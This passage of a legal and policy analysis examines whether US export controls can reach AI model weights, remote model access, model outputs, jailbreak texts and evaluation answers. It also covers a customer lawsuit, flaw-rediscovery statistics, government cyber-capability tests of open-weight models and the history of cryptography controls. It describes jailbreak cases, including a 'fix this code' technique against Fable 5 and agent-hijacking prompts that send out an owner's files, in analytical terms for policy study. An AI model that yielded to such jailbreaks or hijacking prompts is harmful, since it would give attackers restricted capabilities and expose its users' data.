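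BIS never enforced the entry. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a BIS rule published on 19 November, formally repealed it 18 months after BIS had announced the repeal. BIS would now need a new entry or an is-informed letter to require a licence for weights. Mayer Brown suggests the temporary 0Y521 series, which would at least let every developer see the technical threshold at which the government becomes concerned.

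Most lawyers who have written about the order accept that weights can be controlled technology. Rozenshtein calls them "the actual technology item itself", and Harvard Law Review says that giving an employee direct access to them is probably a release. But Mayer Brown points out that the law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some item, and the June letter did not identify the item. Weights are necessary for using the model, but the model consists mostly of its weights, so treating the model as the item is close to circular. Entry 4E091 avoided the problem by naming the weights. The letter instead named "Claude Mythos 5" and "Claude Fable 5", which Mayer Brown says would be the first time Commerce had treated a whole model as controlled technology.

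### Using a model over the internet

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has considered remote access several times for ordinary cloud computing. In 2008 a company asked whether renting out computing power over the internet was an export. BIS (2009) replied that the service was not subject to the EAR because the provider sends the customer no commodity, software or technology. The provider therefore did not have to ask about its customers' nationality, the check that Anthropic could not carry out in June 2026.

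Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) describes a 2011 opinion that extended this reasoning to staff. Under that opinion, a cloud provider does not need deemed-export licences for foreign technicians who have access to customers' controlled data on its network.

The closest precedent is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014). It concerned customers who use an application on an American server without downloading it. Customers use Fable 5 in much the same way. BIS found no export of software, even when the customer was a foreign government and the application contained restricted encryption.

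These opinions help Anthropic but don't settle the matter. Latham & Watkins points out that each depends on its own facts and that BIS never meant them as a complete set of rules. BIS also cautioned in the 2014 opinion that there "may be export of technology" when someone uses software this way.

The 2016 changes to the definitions support the same reading. The Harvard Law Review cites BIS's explanation that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. A foreign national with a Fable 5 account never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code.

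Commerce's best reply is that access allows distillation, the copying that the September advisory described. If a rival can reproduce some of what the weights do by collecting the model's answers, access gives the technology away a little at a time. Against this, Harvard Law Review notes that the deemed-export rule leaves out object code, even though people can sometimes work back from it to the source code. The distillation argument is also too narrow for Commerce's purposes, since it might justify cutting off a customer who sends millions of prompts but gives little reason to restrict an engineer who sends ten.

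Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic could also argue that Fable 5 was so widely available that it counts as published software. That defence looks weaker, because the exclusion for published software requires that the public be able to obtain the software and pass it on. People outside the company could read Fable 5's answers but could not obtain the model.

BIS does have one power that covers services. In its 2009 opinion, it warned that an American company needs a licence if it knows that its service will directly assist missile projects in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere. An AI company that knowingly helped a foreign weapons programme through a chat window could therefore break the rules without exporting anything. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that the service will give such help. A company that merely can't rule out a dangerous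 customer doesn't have that knowledge, so this power would not support a ban on every foreign user.

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS broader authority, in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. According to Latham & Watkins, the bill would let BIS require a license for a foreign person's access over a network to any item subject to the EAR, if the Commerce Secretary found that its use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The sponsors were thinking of Chinese companies that rent American AI chips, but the wording is broad enough to cover a model on a server in Virginia. The user only has to be in a different place from the item, so the bill could also apply to a foreign engineer in San Francisco who uses that model.

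The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, and Mayer Brown described it as still pending on 30 June. The Senate has its own version, which IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* criticises for defining cloud infrastructure services too narrowly.

Both Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein treat the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power today. Senator Dave McCormick, who sponsors the Senate version, has said the same about remote use of chips. But a pending bill is only modest evidence of what existing law means, because legislators sometimes vote to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

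BIS's November rule is stronger evidence that the agency does not consider remote use an export. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad, but it controls shipments of hardware. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies based in China or in other countries under US arms embargoes. If BIS thought that remote use was already an export, it could have regulated that use directly. The rule does not cover prompts sent to a model on American servers.

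### What the model writes back

The caveat in the 2014 opinion points to a better argument for the government, which is that a model's answer may itself be controlled technology. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* makes this argument. The legal definitions depend on what information is for, not on whether a person or a machine produced it. A sound design for a missile guidance system would help a foreign army as much if it came from a chatbot as from a stolen file.

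The Law Reform Institute tested whether AI models would produce information controlled under the State Department's arms rules, with help from an expert on those rules. The testers asked publicly available models from four leading American developers straightforward questions about several categories of military equipment, without using jailbreaks. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category. The testers did not build anything to check whether the answers were correct, so the information may be wrong.

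Sending such an answer to a user in Shanghai is an export, and Just Security argues that the exporter is the developer, which decides who gets access and what the model will refuse. Civil liability for export violations does not depend on fault, so a developer could be liable even when the user obtained the answer through a jailbreak.

In its 2009 opinion, however, BIS said that a company renting out computers is not the exporter when a customer exports data produced on them. But those customers were running set programs on their own data. An AI company supplies the program and much of the knowledge in the answer, so it is closer to a consultant than to a company that rents out computers. The 2009 opinion lists consulting among the ways of passing on technology.

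Developers could also argue that models mostly repeat what is already public. Just Security replies that a model can combine scattered facts into guidance that no single source contains, and that a private answer to one user is not a publication. The point about private answers seems right, but the point about combining facts is harder to apply, since someone would have to decide how much rearranging turns public facts into new technology.

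The theory justifies controlling particular answers to particular people, but the June order restricted much more than that. Rozenshtein thinks the theory could cover Fable 5's help with cyberattacks, because tools for such attacks are subject to the EAR. Harvard Law Review objects that the letter named two models and no outputs, and that answers nobody has yet requested are only potential. The theory could justify a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters could not block the controlled answers, which the two sides disputed.

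Strict enforcement would also be nearly impossible. An expert may need hours to decide whether one piece of technical information is controlled, and the answer can depend on the user's nationality, which the user can misstate. Just Security therefore recommends that the agencies focus on the most sensitive fields and consider what foreign models can already do.

### The text of a jailbreak

A jailbreak is hard to fit into the definitions because it often contains very little information. Amazon's technique consisted largely of asking Fable 5 to "fix this code". An entry on the control list would normally cover those words only if they were "required" for a listed item, meaning peculiarly responsible for the features that make the item controlled.

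For an attack on a computer, the information that fits this definition is the details of the flaw and the code that exploits it. A jailbreak contains neither and only gets the model to produce them. A universal jailbreak is even further from the definition, because the same text might unlock malware, instructions for a nerve agent and abusive jokes, so it is not peculiarly responsible for any of them.

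The nearest entry covers technology for developing "intrusion software", meaning programs that defeat a device's defences to extract data or run commands from outside. A jailbreak also defeats a defence, but it usually just makes a model answer a question. A prompt that hijacks an AI agent and makes it send out its owner's files comes closer to the definition.

The government could argue instead that a jailbreak is information needed to operate the model in a certain way, since the definition of technology includes information for operating an item. Even then, no entry on the list covers the model, so the jailbreak would probably be EAR99 and need no licence for most destinations. BIS could still require a licence by sending a letter to whoever held the jailbreak, because the power that Lutnick cited in June applies to any item subject to the EAR, whether or not it is on the list. That power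 would not apply if a court decided that a jailbreak is not technology at all.

Some jailbreaks contain technical content. A tester might put most of a chemical weapon recipe in the prompt to get a model to complete it. The law could control that prompt because of the recipe, just as it could control the same text in a laboratory notebook.

In most cases, publishing a jailbreak would take it out of the reach of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). When BIS rewrote its definition of "published", one commenter complained that posting technology online was a loophole, because the website might be obscure and the posting brief. Another warned of intentional abuse. BIS nevertheless confirmed in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) that published technology is not subject to those regulations. It agreed that the definition did not address information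 posted by someone other than its rightful owner, and left such cases to other laws.

A licensing rule for jailbreaks would therefore have a perverse effect. A tester might need a licence to show a jailbreak privately to a Chinese colleague, but not to post it on X, where anyone, including the colleague, could read it. BIS could close that gap by keeping jailbreaks controlled after publication, as it does with some encryption software. But BIS would then be licensing publication, which led to the lawsuits over encryption in the 1990s.

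### Evaluations and nuclear secrets

A model's score on an evaluation contains no instructions for making anything, so it is probably not controlled technology. The evaluation's reference answers could be, because the control list includes dangerous pathogens and the technology required to produce them. If unpublished reference answers explain how to grow a listed pathogen, BIS needs no new rule to control them, and a laboratory may already need a licence to show them to a foreign employee.

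Export controls already affect what researchers include in published evaluations. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,668 multiple-choice questions that measure whether a model has knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction or attack computer systems. Li and colleagues report that they filtered the questions to remove sensitive and export-controlled information. Many questions instead test related knowledge, such as an earlier step or a similar method, on the assumption that a model with this knowledge will tend to have the dangerous knowledge too.

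This approach lets anyone use the test, including developers abroad. But it also means the test measures danger indirectly, and a model could do well on it without being able to help with the steps that Li and colleagues left out.

Publication would have taken ordinary dual-use information out of the EAR anyway, but the State Department's arms rules are stricter. Just Security explains that information enters the "public domain" under those rules only through particular channels, such as bookshops, public libraries and fundamental research at universities. The rules cover some chemical and biological agents as well as guns and missiles. A careful publisher therefore has to check the content before posting it and can't rely on posting to exempt it.

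Nuclear weapons come under a separate and stricter law. The Atomic Energy Act defines "restricted data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, on the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and on the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. The government interprets this to cover information no matter who produced it. Americans without a clearance are barred from it just as foreigners are, and publishing it does not lift the restriction, as it would under the EAR. A company that wrote its own detailed test of bomb design could therefore create restricted data that its staff are not allowed to hold. WMDP has no nuclear section. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US stockpile, has itself tested some of Anthropic's models for nuclear risks.

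In 1979 the government used this law to get a federal judge in Wisconsin to temporarily bar the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar material, so no appeals court decided whether Congress can make a private citizen's ideas secret from the moment they are created. Congress has passed no equivalent law for biology, hacking or AI.

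### The encryption cases and free speech

In the 1990s, three men sued over export rules on encryption, which the government then treated as a military technology. Their cases are the closest courts have come to deciding whether officials can require a license to export a jailbreak.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. He wanted to publish the program and a paper explaining it, but the State Department told him he needed a licence. A federal district court held that source code is speech and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. United States*. The panel objected that officials had almost unlimited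 discretion and faced no firm deadline, and that applicants could not ask a court to review a refusal.

The Ninth Circuit withdrew that opinion a few months later so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. The panel's opinion therefore binds no court, although its reasoning remains influential.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department let him export a printed book chapter containing code but required a licence to put the programs online. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court did not strike down the licensing rules. It sent the case back to the lower court because the rules had since changed, and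 said that national security could sometimes outweigh the interest in free speech. The holding on source code still binds federal courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee.

Philip Karn, an engineer, asked to export Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* along with a disk containing source code printed in the book. The State Department allowed the book but required a licence for the disk. In 1996 a federal judge in Washington dismissed Karn's suit. The judge assumed that the code was speech but found that the government was regulating what the disk could do rather than the ideas on it. An appeals court sent the case back in 1997, after control of most encryption had passed to the Commerce Department, without settling the free speech question. *Karn* helps supporters of licensing the most of the three cases, but it has only the authority of one trial judge.

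These rulings suggest a court would look closely at what kind of text a jailbreak is. A written explanation of why a technique works resembles Bernstein's paper, and a report on an evaluation is ordinary scientific writing. But some jailbreaks are strings of apparent nonsense found by computer search. Nobody reads those for their ideas, so they are more like Karn's disk. Plain requests such as "fix this code" are somewhere in between, and a judge might find it odd to treat such a short, ordinary phrase as a controlled item.

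In *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978), the Ninth Circuit also upheld controls on technical know-how, but only after reading the arms rules narrowly to cover technical data with a significant and direct connection to an item on the munitions list. If courts applied the same approach to the EAR, the government's trouble in saying what a jailbreak is "required" for would become a constitutional problem too. The law firm Stagg, P.C. asked the Supreme Court to consider the licensing of technical information in its *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2017), but the Court did not take the case.

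The encryption cases give less guidance on model weights. Those cases concerned source code, which programmers write and read, whereas training produces weights automatically and people can barely interpret them. Vagle's *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but proposes that any licensing system for them include First Amendment protections regardless. This is sensible because a court that later found weights to be speech would have less reason to strike the system down. Under the *Bernstein* panel's reasoning, the protections would have to include standards that limit officials' discretion, a deadline for decisions and prompt court review.

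The June order had no such features, and Commerce had published no criteria for lifting it. Six days after the order arrived, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for criteria in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

The customer that sued on 23 June was Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), the company depended on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada. Legion described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential". It asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime. Anthropic did not join the suit.

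Legion mainly argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which stops the president from using sanctions to restrict "informational materials". Fable 5 and its answers arguably qualify, according to Harvard Law Review. But the EAR have no such limit, and Lutnick had not based his letter on the sanctions statute, so this argument was probably the weaker one.

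The four House members raised another possible ground. Lutnick had relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies, and the same section of the statute provides for an interagency process and public notice in identifying those technologies. The members asked whether Commerce had followed that process and, if not, why it thought it could skip it. Kessler answered in July that the rules required no interagency review before the letter, a view no court has tested.

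Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access to the models, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a note from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. No judge ruled on whether using a model is an export or whether the letter was lawful.

The next company to sue would face the same difficulty, because BIS can lift a letter before a court has time to decide. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts BIS's decisions from judicial review under the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people normally use to challenge a federal agency. A plaintiff would have to show that BIS had violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded the powers Congress gave it.

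## Would restricting the knowledge keep it from attackers?

Suppose Congress or BIS closed the gaps in the law, so that a tester needed a licence to describe a jailbreak to a foreign colleague. The rule would prevent harm only if attackers couldn't soon find another way to do it. Its effect would depend on how quickly outsiders discover the technique themselves, whether they already have a tool that works as well, and whether the developer fixes the model while the technique is still secret.

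No one seems to have measured how often two people independently find the same jailbreak. Researchers have studied the question for ordinary software, though, because intelligence agencies face a similar choice. An agency that discovers a flaw in a web browser can tell the company that makes the browser, or it can keep quiet and use the flaw for spying, betting that nobody hostile will find it too.

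### How often two people find the same flaw

Two studies from 2017 reached very different answers. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND report by Ablon and Bogart (2017), draws on records of 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, kept by a private group that finds unknown flaws and writes exploits for them. Ablon and Bogart estimated that an organisation that checked its stockpile at regular intervals and threw out any exploit whose flaw someone else had made public would lose 5.76% of the stockpile in the median year and 0.87% in the median 90-day period. Over the full 14 years, outsiders disclosed about 40% of the flaws.

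*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used software developers' records instead. It covered 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. It counted a flaw as rediscovered if two separate parties reported it. The overall rate was 12.7%, with 10.8% in Chrome, 14% in Firefox and 21.9% in Android. The rate for OpenSSL was only 3.5%, but its records were patchy. For example, they list only one discoverer for Heartbleed, a flaw that two teams found within days of each other after it had gone unnoticed for years.

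These are corrected figures. In *What You See Is What You Get* (2017), Herr and Schneier, two of the researchers, admitted that they had counted duplicate reports generated by Google's own testing software. Fixing this and rechecking the Firefox data lowered the rates for both browsers by about three percentage points. They also withdrew a claim about how many of the flaws the National Security Agency keeps secret would be found by other people, because nobody outside the government knows which flaws the agency has.

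The two studies differ partly because they looked at different flaws. RAND's source collected flaws useful for breaking into computers, and Ablon and Bogart suggest that such groups search in different places and use different methods from people who report bugs to companies. Developers' records contain more of the flaws that common automated tools find. Severity may matter too. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties, told Herr and colleagues that its most serious flaws had a rediscovery rate of 16.9%, compared with 28.1% for the next level down.

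RAND's data can also support a higher rate than its headline figure. In a separate analysis of 127 exploits with known dates, Ablon and Bogart estimated that the average exploit survives 6.9 years before someone else discloses the flaw. If the risk is constant, that is about 13% a year. The headline figure is lower probably because it is a median across years and because the stockpile included exploits whose status was uncertain.

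Neither study directly measures how often attackers rediscover a known flaw. Both rely on disclosures, so they miss spies and criminals who find a flaw and keep it secret. But they also count many rediscoveries by people who were trying to get the flaw fixed and are no threat.

### How the risk grows with time

A simple formula shows how these rates affect the value of a secret. Let *r* be the chance that some outsider finds the flaw in one period, such as a year. The chance that everyone misses it in that period is 1 − *r*. If the risk stays constant, the chance that everyone misses it for *t* periods in a row is (1 − *r*)^*t*. The chance that someone has found it by then is therefore:

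1 − (1 − *r*)^*t*

Three months is *t* = 0.25 for a yearly rate and *t* = 3 for a monthly one. A rate of 20% a month therefore gives 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, over three months. The table applies the formula to RAND's yearly rate, a rate close to Android's, and a much faster rate that is an assumption. The first column uses 19 days because Anthropic took that long to produce a fix after Amazon's warning in June.

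| Rate of discovery | Found within 19 days | Found within three months | Found within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% a year | 0.3% | 1.5% | 5.7% |
| 20% a year | 1.2% | 5% | 20% |
| 20% a month (assumed) | 13% | 49% | 93% |

The assumed rate is plausible for a jailbreak of a popular model, because many people can look for one. If 1,000 people are trying and each has a 1 in 4,500 chance of success in a given month, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 20%.

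Real discoveries don't arrive at a constant rate. RAND's 90-day figure of 0.87% is below the formula's 1.5%. For Android, the formula converts a yearly rate of 21.9% to about 6% over three months, but Herr and colleagues found that 20.2% of flaws had been rediscovered by then. For Chrome, the three-month figure was 9.5%, while the formula gives less than 3%. In both products, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. This is partly an effect of the method, since people stop reporting a flaw once a fix is public. People may also often search the same code with the same tools at about the same time. If jailbreaks follow the Android pattern, much of the risk falls in the first few weeks, before the developer has finished a fix.

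A licensing rule does not lower *r*, which measures what outsiders find without help. It can only reduce the separate risk that someone who knows the secret passes it on or lets it be stolen. The National Security Agency's staff already worked under far stricter secrecy rules than the deemed-export rule, yet a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the agency, including one that made the WannaCry worm possible.

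### How long safeguards hold out

The closest evidence on jailbreaks is how much work experts need to find them. Britain's AI Security Institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. But of two models released six months apart, one took experts 40 times as much work to break as the other for certain kinds of malicious request.

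The time needed to break a model's safeguards still varied widely in 2026. AISI broke GPT-5.5's in under six hours, but thousands of hours of testing had found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 by its release, and Anthropic still knew of none on 30 June.

Keeping a technique secret helps more when attackers would struggle to find a substitute. If a specialist can break a model in an afternoon, hiding one technique delays a skilled attacker by an afternoon. A universal jailbreak of Fable 5 would be much harder to replace, so an attacker who didn't learn of it might go without one for a long time. Amazon's "fix this code" technique was relatively easy to replace.

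The time experts take also understates how much a ready-made technique helps a beginner, who might never find one alone. Secrecy therefore protects better against unskilled attackers than against the foreign intelligence services that Lutnick named in his June letter.

No one appears to have published a figure for how often a technique that works on one model also works on others. The R Street Institute said that Amazon's technique also worked on GPT-5.5, but that is a single case. If many techniques transfer, they are harder to keep secret, because users of any affected model might discover them by accident.

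### What attackers could use instead

A jailbreak helps attackers only if it lets them do something they can't do with the tools they already have. Judging by Anthropic's tests, Amazon's technique did not. A jailbreak that unlocked everything Mythos 5 can do would help attackers, unless they could download an equally capable model.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) suggests that they could not in July 2026. The two government institutes tested Moonshot's new model shortly before the planned release of its weights. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released them.

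ExploitBench tests how far a model can get from a known flaw towards a working attack. It uses 41 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages. Kimi K3 scored 32%, while GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model for hacking, scored 24%. But Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The best American models reached it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

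The other test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, compared with six and seven times for the two strongest models. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, poorly defended networks by itself if someone directs it and gives it a way in. The simulation was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network and the designers had built in a route through it.

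The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards for these tests, so, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out, the results don't compare Kimi K3 with the products customers get. This is still the right comparison for judging how valuable a jailbreak is, because a complete jailbreak would give an attacker something close to the model without its safeguards. By those figures, a complete jailbreak would have been very valuable in July. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks during the tests.

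That advantage may not last long. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap between open and closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. A full attempt at the simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 with Opus 4.6. But two closed models made an unusually large jump in April, and AISI does not assume that open models will match it on the same timetable.

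Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, argue that withholding technology has already failed. They say that years of chip restrictions pushed China to build cheaper models and give them away, and that Chinese open-weight models now handle about 61% of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Usage is weak evidence that withholding failed, because customers may choose a model for its price. The hacking tests show that a gap remained in July, and keeping a secret for four months can still be useful if defenders repair their systems in that time.

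An attacker who couldn't get the reference answers to a biology evaluation would most likely use a model instead. AISI found that people without expertise who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. If a model will give that kind of help, restricting a test's answers protects less than it used to, because an attacker can use whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards.

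### What a developer can repair

A closed model is in some ways easier to repair than ordinary software. Users often take months to install a security update, but a closed model runs on the developer's computers, so a fix reaches every customer at once. If an outsider has the assumed 20% chance of finding the technique each month, the chance of that happening before the fix falls from 49% to 13% when the fix takes 19 days instead of three months.

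But attackers move faster too. The group in RAND's study took a median of 22 days to turn a newly found flaw into a working exploit, which gave defenders a little extra time. A jailbreak needs no such work because it takes effect when someone types it.

Blocking one jailbreak technique doesn't block all similar ones, so a detailed account of an old jailbreak could still help someone find a new one. There may therefore be some reason to withhold the details even after the fix, though that reason is weaker if the fix covers a whole class of techniques.

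Keeping a jailbreak of an open-weight model secret would achieve little. The developer cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded, and, as AISI explains, anyone who has the weights can often remove the trained refusals easily. A developer that wants to prevent misuse has to decide before release whether the model is too dangerous to publish.

Once published, the answers to a dangerous evaluation can't be taken back either. AISI therefore publishes scores and general descriptions of its tests but withholds the details of high-risk tasks. It decides for itself what to withhold from each test, and the public still learns how capable the models are.

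### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI revealed a larger secret in a joint statement. Each company had been testing models it had not yet released, and each, working independently, had discovered flaws in cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they are as old as the methods. The companies said the public faced no immediate threat.

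The companies promptly told the US government about their findings and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They have limited access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and are strengthening safeguards so that those models don't help others develop similar attacks.

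They did publish what defenders most need to know, that a replacement already exists. The US standards agency NIST has "post-quantum" standards, designed to resist attack by quantum computers, that use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Both companies had planned to move their own systems to these standards several years from now, but will now do so in the first half of 2027 and finish critical systems earlier.

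This is the best current argument for keeping a dangerous finding secret without an export order. A bank can switch to the new standards without knowing how the old ones fail, but a developer can't easily block a jailbreak it hasn't seen. The models involved were also unreleased, so the companies' customers could not use them to repeat the discovery. And the affected cryptography is in use, unlike that in some earlier findings. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) publicly described how a model had found better attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher, but neither attack affected any system in operation.

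The companies don't expect the secret to last. "American labs are not the only research labs," they wrote, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Two laboratories had already found weaknesses independently, though it is unclear from the statement whether they found the same ones. Even a modest chance of discovery adds up when a repair is slow. If an outsider has a 20% chance of finding a flaw each year, the chance of finding it within three years is 49%, the same as over three months at 20% a month. Secrecy can protect the internet only while people are replacing the old cryptography, so the speed of that work matters more than how well the companies keep the secret.

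The secrecy also did harm. Outsiders could not judge how serious the flaws were, and the government's first announcements did not help. On 2 December, three federal bodies said there was no immediate and widespread threat, while the National Security Agency, in a separate notice, called the discoveries "a significant threat", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets before the companies and the administration coordinated their statements. Organisations with limited budgets still don't know which of their systems to replace first, while rival laboratories now know that there are flaws to find.

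The companies themselves chose the restrictions described in the statement, which mentions neither export licences nor nationality. A deemed-export rule could have added penalties for telling a foreign colleague, but it could not have stopped a laboratory abroad from studying the same mathematics. The voluntary approach depended on two companies that wanted to keep the secret and were willing to call the government, so it gives little guidance about someone who finds a vulnerability and would rather publish or sell it.

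## What export controls did to cryptography and to research on software flaws

Cryptography is the study of making and breaking secret codes. Until the 1970s, governments did almost all the work in the field. In the United States the main authority was the National Security Agency (NSA), which reads other countries' messages and protects America's own. When university researchers began to publish on cryptography, officials tried to use export law to slow them down, and later did the same to software companies. People could partly measure how the controls affected products, but the effects on researchers and engineers are harder to determine, and most of the evidence for them comes from individual cases.

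### The 1977 letter

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a method that lets two people who have never met agree on a secret key over an open line. The NSA regarded the technique as classified, although it accepted that the two had worked without secret material, according to an internal agency history cited by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) in Stanford's alumni magazine.

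In July 1977, J. A. Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a conference that included more of his group's work. Meyer warned that the institute and its authors might be breaking the arms-export rules. He gave only a home address, but reporters found that he worked for the NSA. The agency's new director, Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, denied that it had tried to suppress research. A Senate committee found that Meyer had written on his own initiative, according to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982).

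Hellman asked Stanford's lawyer for advice. The lawyer thought publication was legal but could not rule out a prosecution, and he recommended that two graduate students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, not present their own papers. They were not Stanford employees, so the university might have had trouble justifying their legal bills. Both students wanted to present anyway until they spoke to their families, so they stood on stage while Hellman gave their talks. The government took no action.

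The letter had no legal force, but it changed who spoke. Hellman had earlier asked the NSA which subjects to avoid so that he could stay out of its way, and its staff would not tell him.

The government used formal powers against inventors. George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, applied for a patent on an encryption device. The Patent Office ordered him under the Invention Secrecy Act not to disclose how the device worked and threatened him with two years in prison if he did. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for an inexpensive voice scrambler. The government lifted both orders in 1978 after public protests.

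The NSA also tried to influence which research got money. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of university science, agreed to let the agency review proposals on cryptography. In 1980 Inman objected to proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest because he thought publishing the results would harm national security. The NSF funded both. Adleman's award required him to report any results that might need classification and to delay publishing them for up to 60 days while officials decided.

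By then the NSA had approved a grant that Rivest used to develop RSA, a system that came to protect most encrypted internet traffic. Corrigan-Gibbs reports that the NSA's own history suggests it would have tried to block the grant if its reviewers had understood what Rivest would do with the money. If the agency had succeeded, few people outside it would have known that the country had lost this research.

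### The voluntary review of papers

Inman first wanted a law restricting cryptography much as the Atomic Energy Act restricts nuclear data, but the idea had no chance in Congress. Diffie and Landau (2002) call the attempt "a dramatic failure". He then looked for a scheme that researchers would accept.

In 1980, the American Council on Education set up a nine-member study group that included the NSA's chief lawyer. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. It proposed that the NSA invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two appointed by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors would not have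 to take part or follow the advice.

Davida, the only member to dissent, doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge about working systems. He also feared that a voluntary scheme would become compulsory.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and objected to two, settling both cases with the authors. It still worried that a "blockbuster" paper could slip through, especially as more people entered the field. The review lasted about a decade, until commercial uses of cryptography outgrew it. Kenneth Pierce had already judged the scheme a failure in his 1984 law review article, *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*.

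The scheme put little burden on researchers, but its benefit is unclear because an author who expected an objection could choose not to take part. Wallerstein also doubted that other fields could copy it easily. Cryptography then had a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA had the expertise to judge each paper and rarely found a problem.

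Jailbreaks don't fit that description, since anyone with an account can look for one. The specialists who write evaluations of biological weapons come closer, because they are a small group and a government laboratory could assess their work. Voluntary review might therefore suit them, even if it would not work for jailbreaks.

### Foreign students and colleagues

Encryption counted as a munition, so the State Department licensed its export under the arms rules. In 1980 the department reminded researchers that they needed its approval before disclosing technical data on cryptography to foreign nationals, even informally. It exempted general mathematics and basic theory, and required no approval for publication within the United States. A researcher might therefore need permission to tell a foreign colleague something she was free to publish. A licensing rule for jailbreaks under the EAR would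 produce the same odd result.

The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), part of a study of cryptography policy, found that people were unsure whether the rules allowed them to teach cryptography to a class with foreign graduate students, or to let foreign citizens in the United States work on a product's source code. The government rarely enforced these rules, but people could break them without realising. Companies said the rules limited whom they could hire, and restricted them much more than universities, which the principle of academic freedom partly protected.

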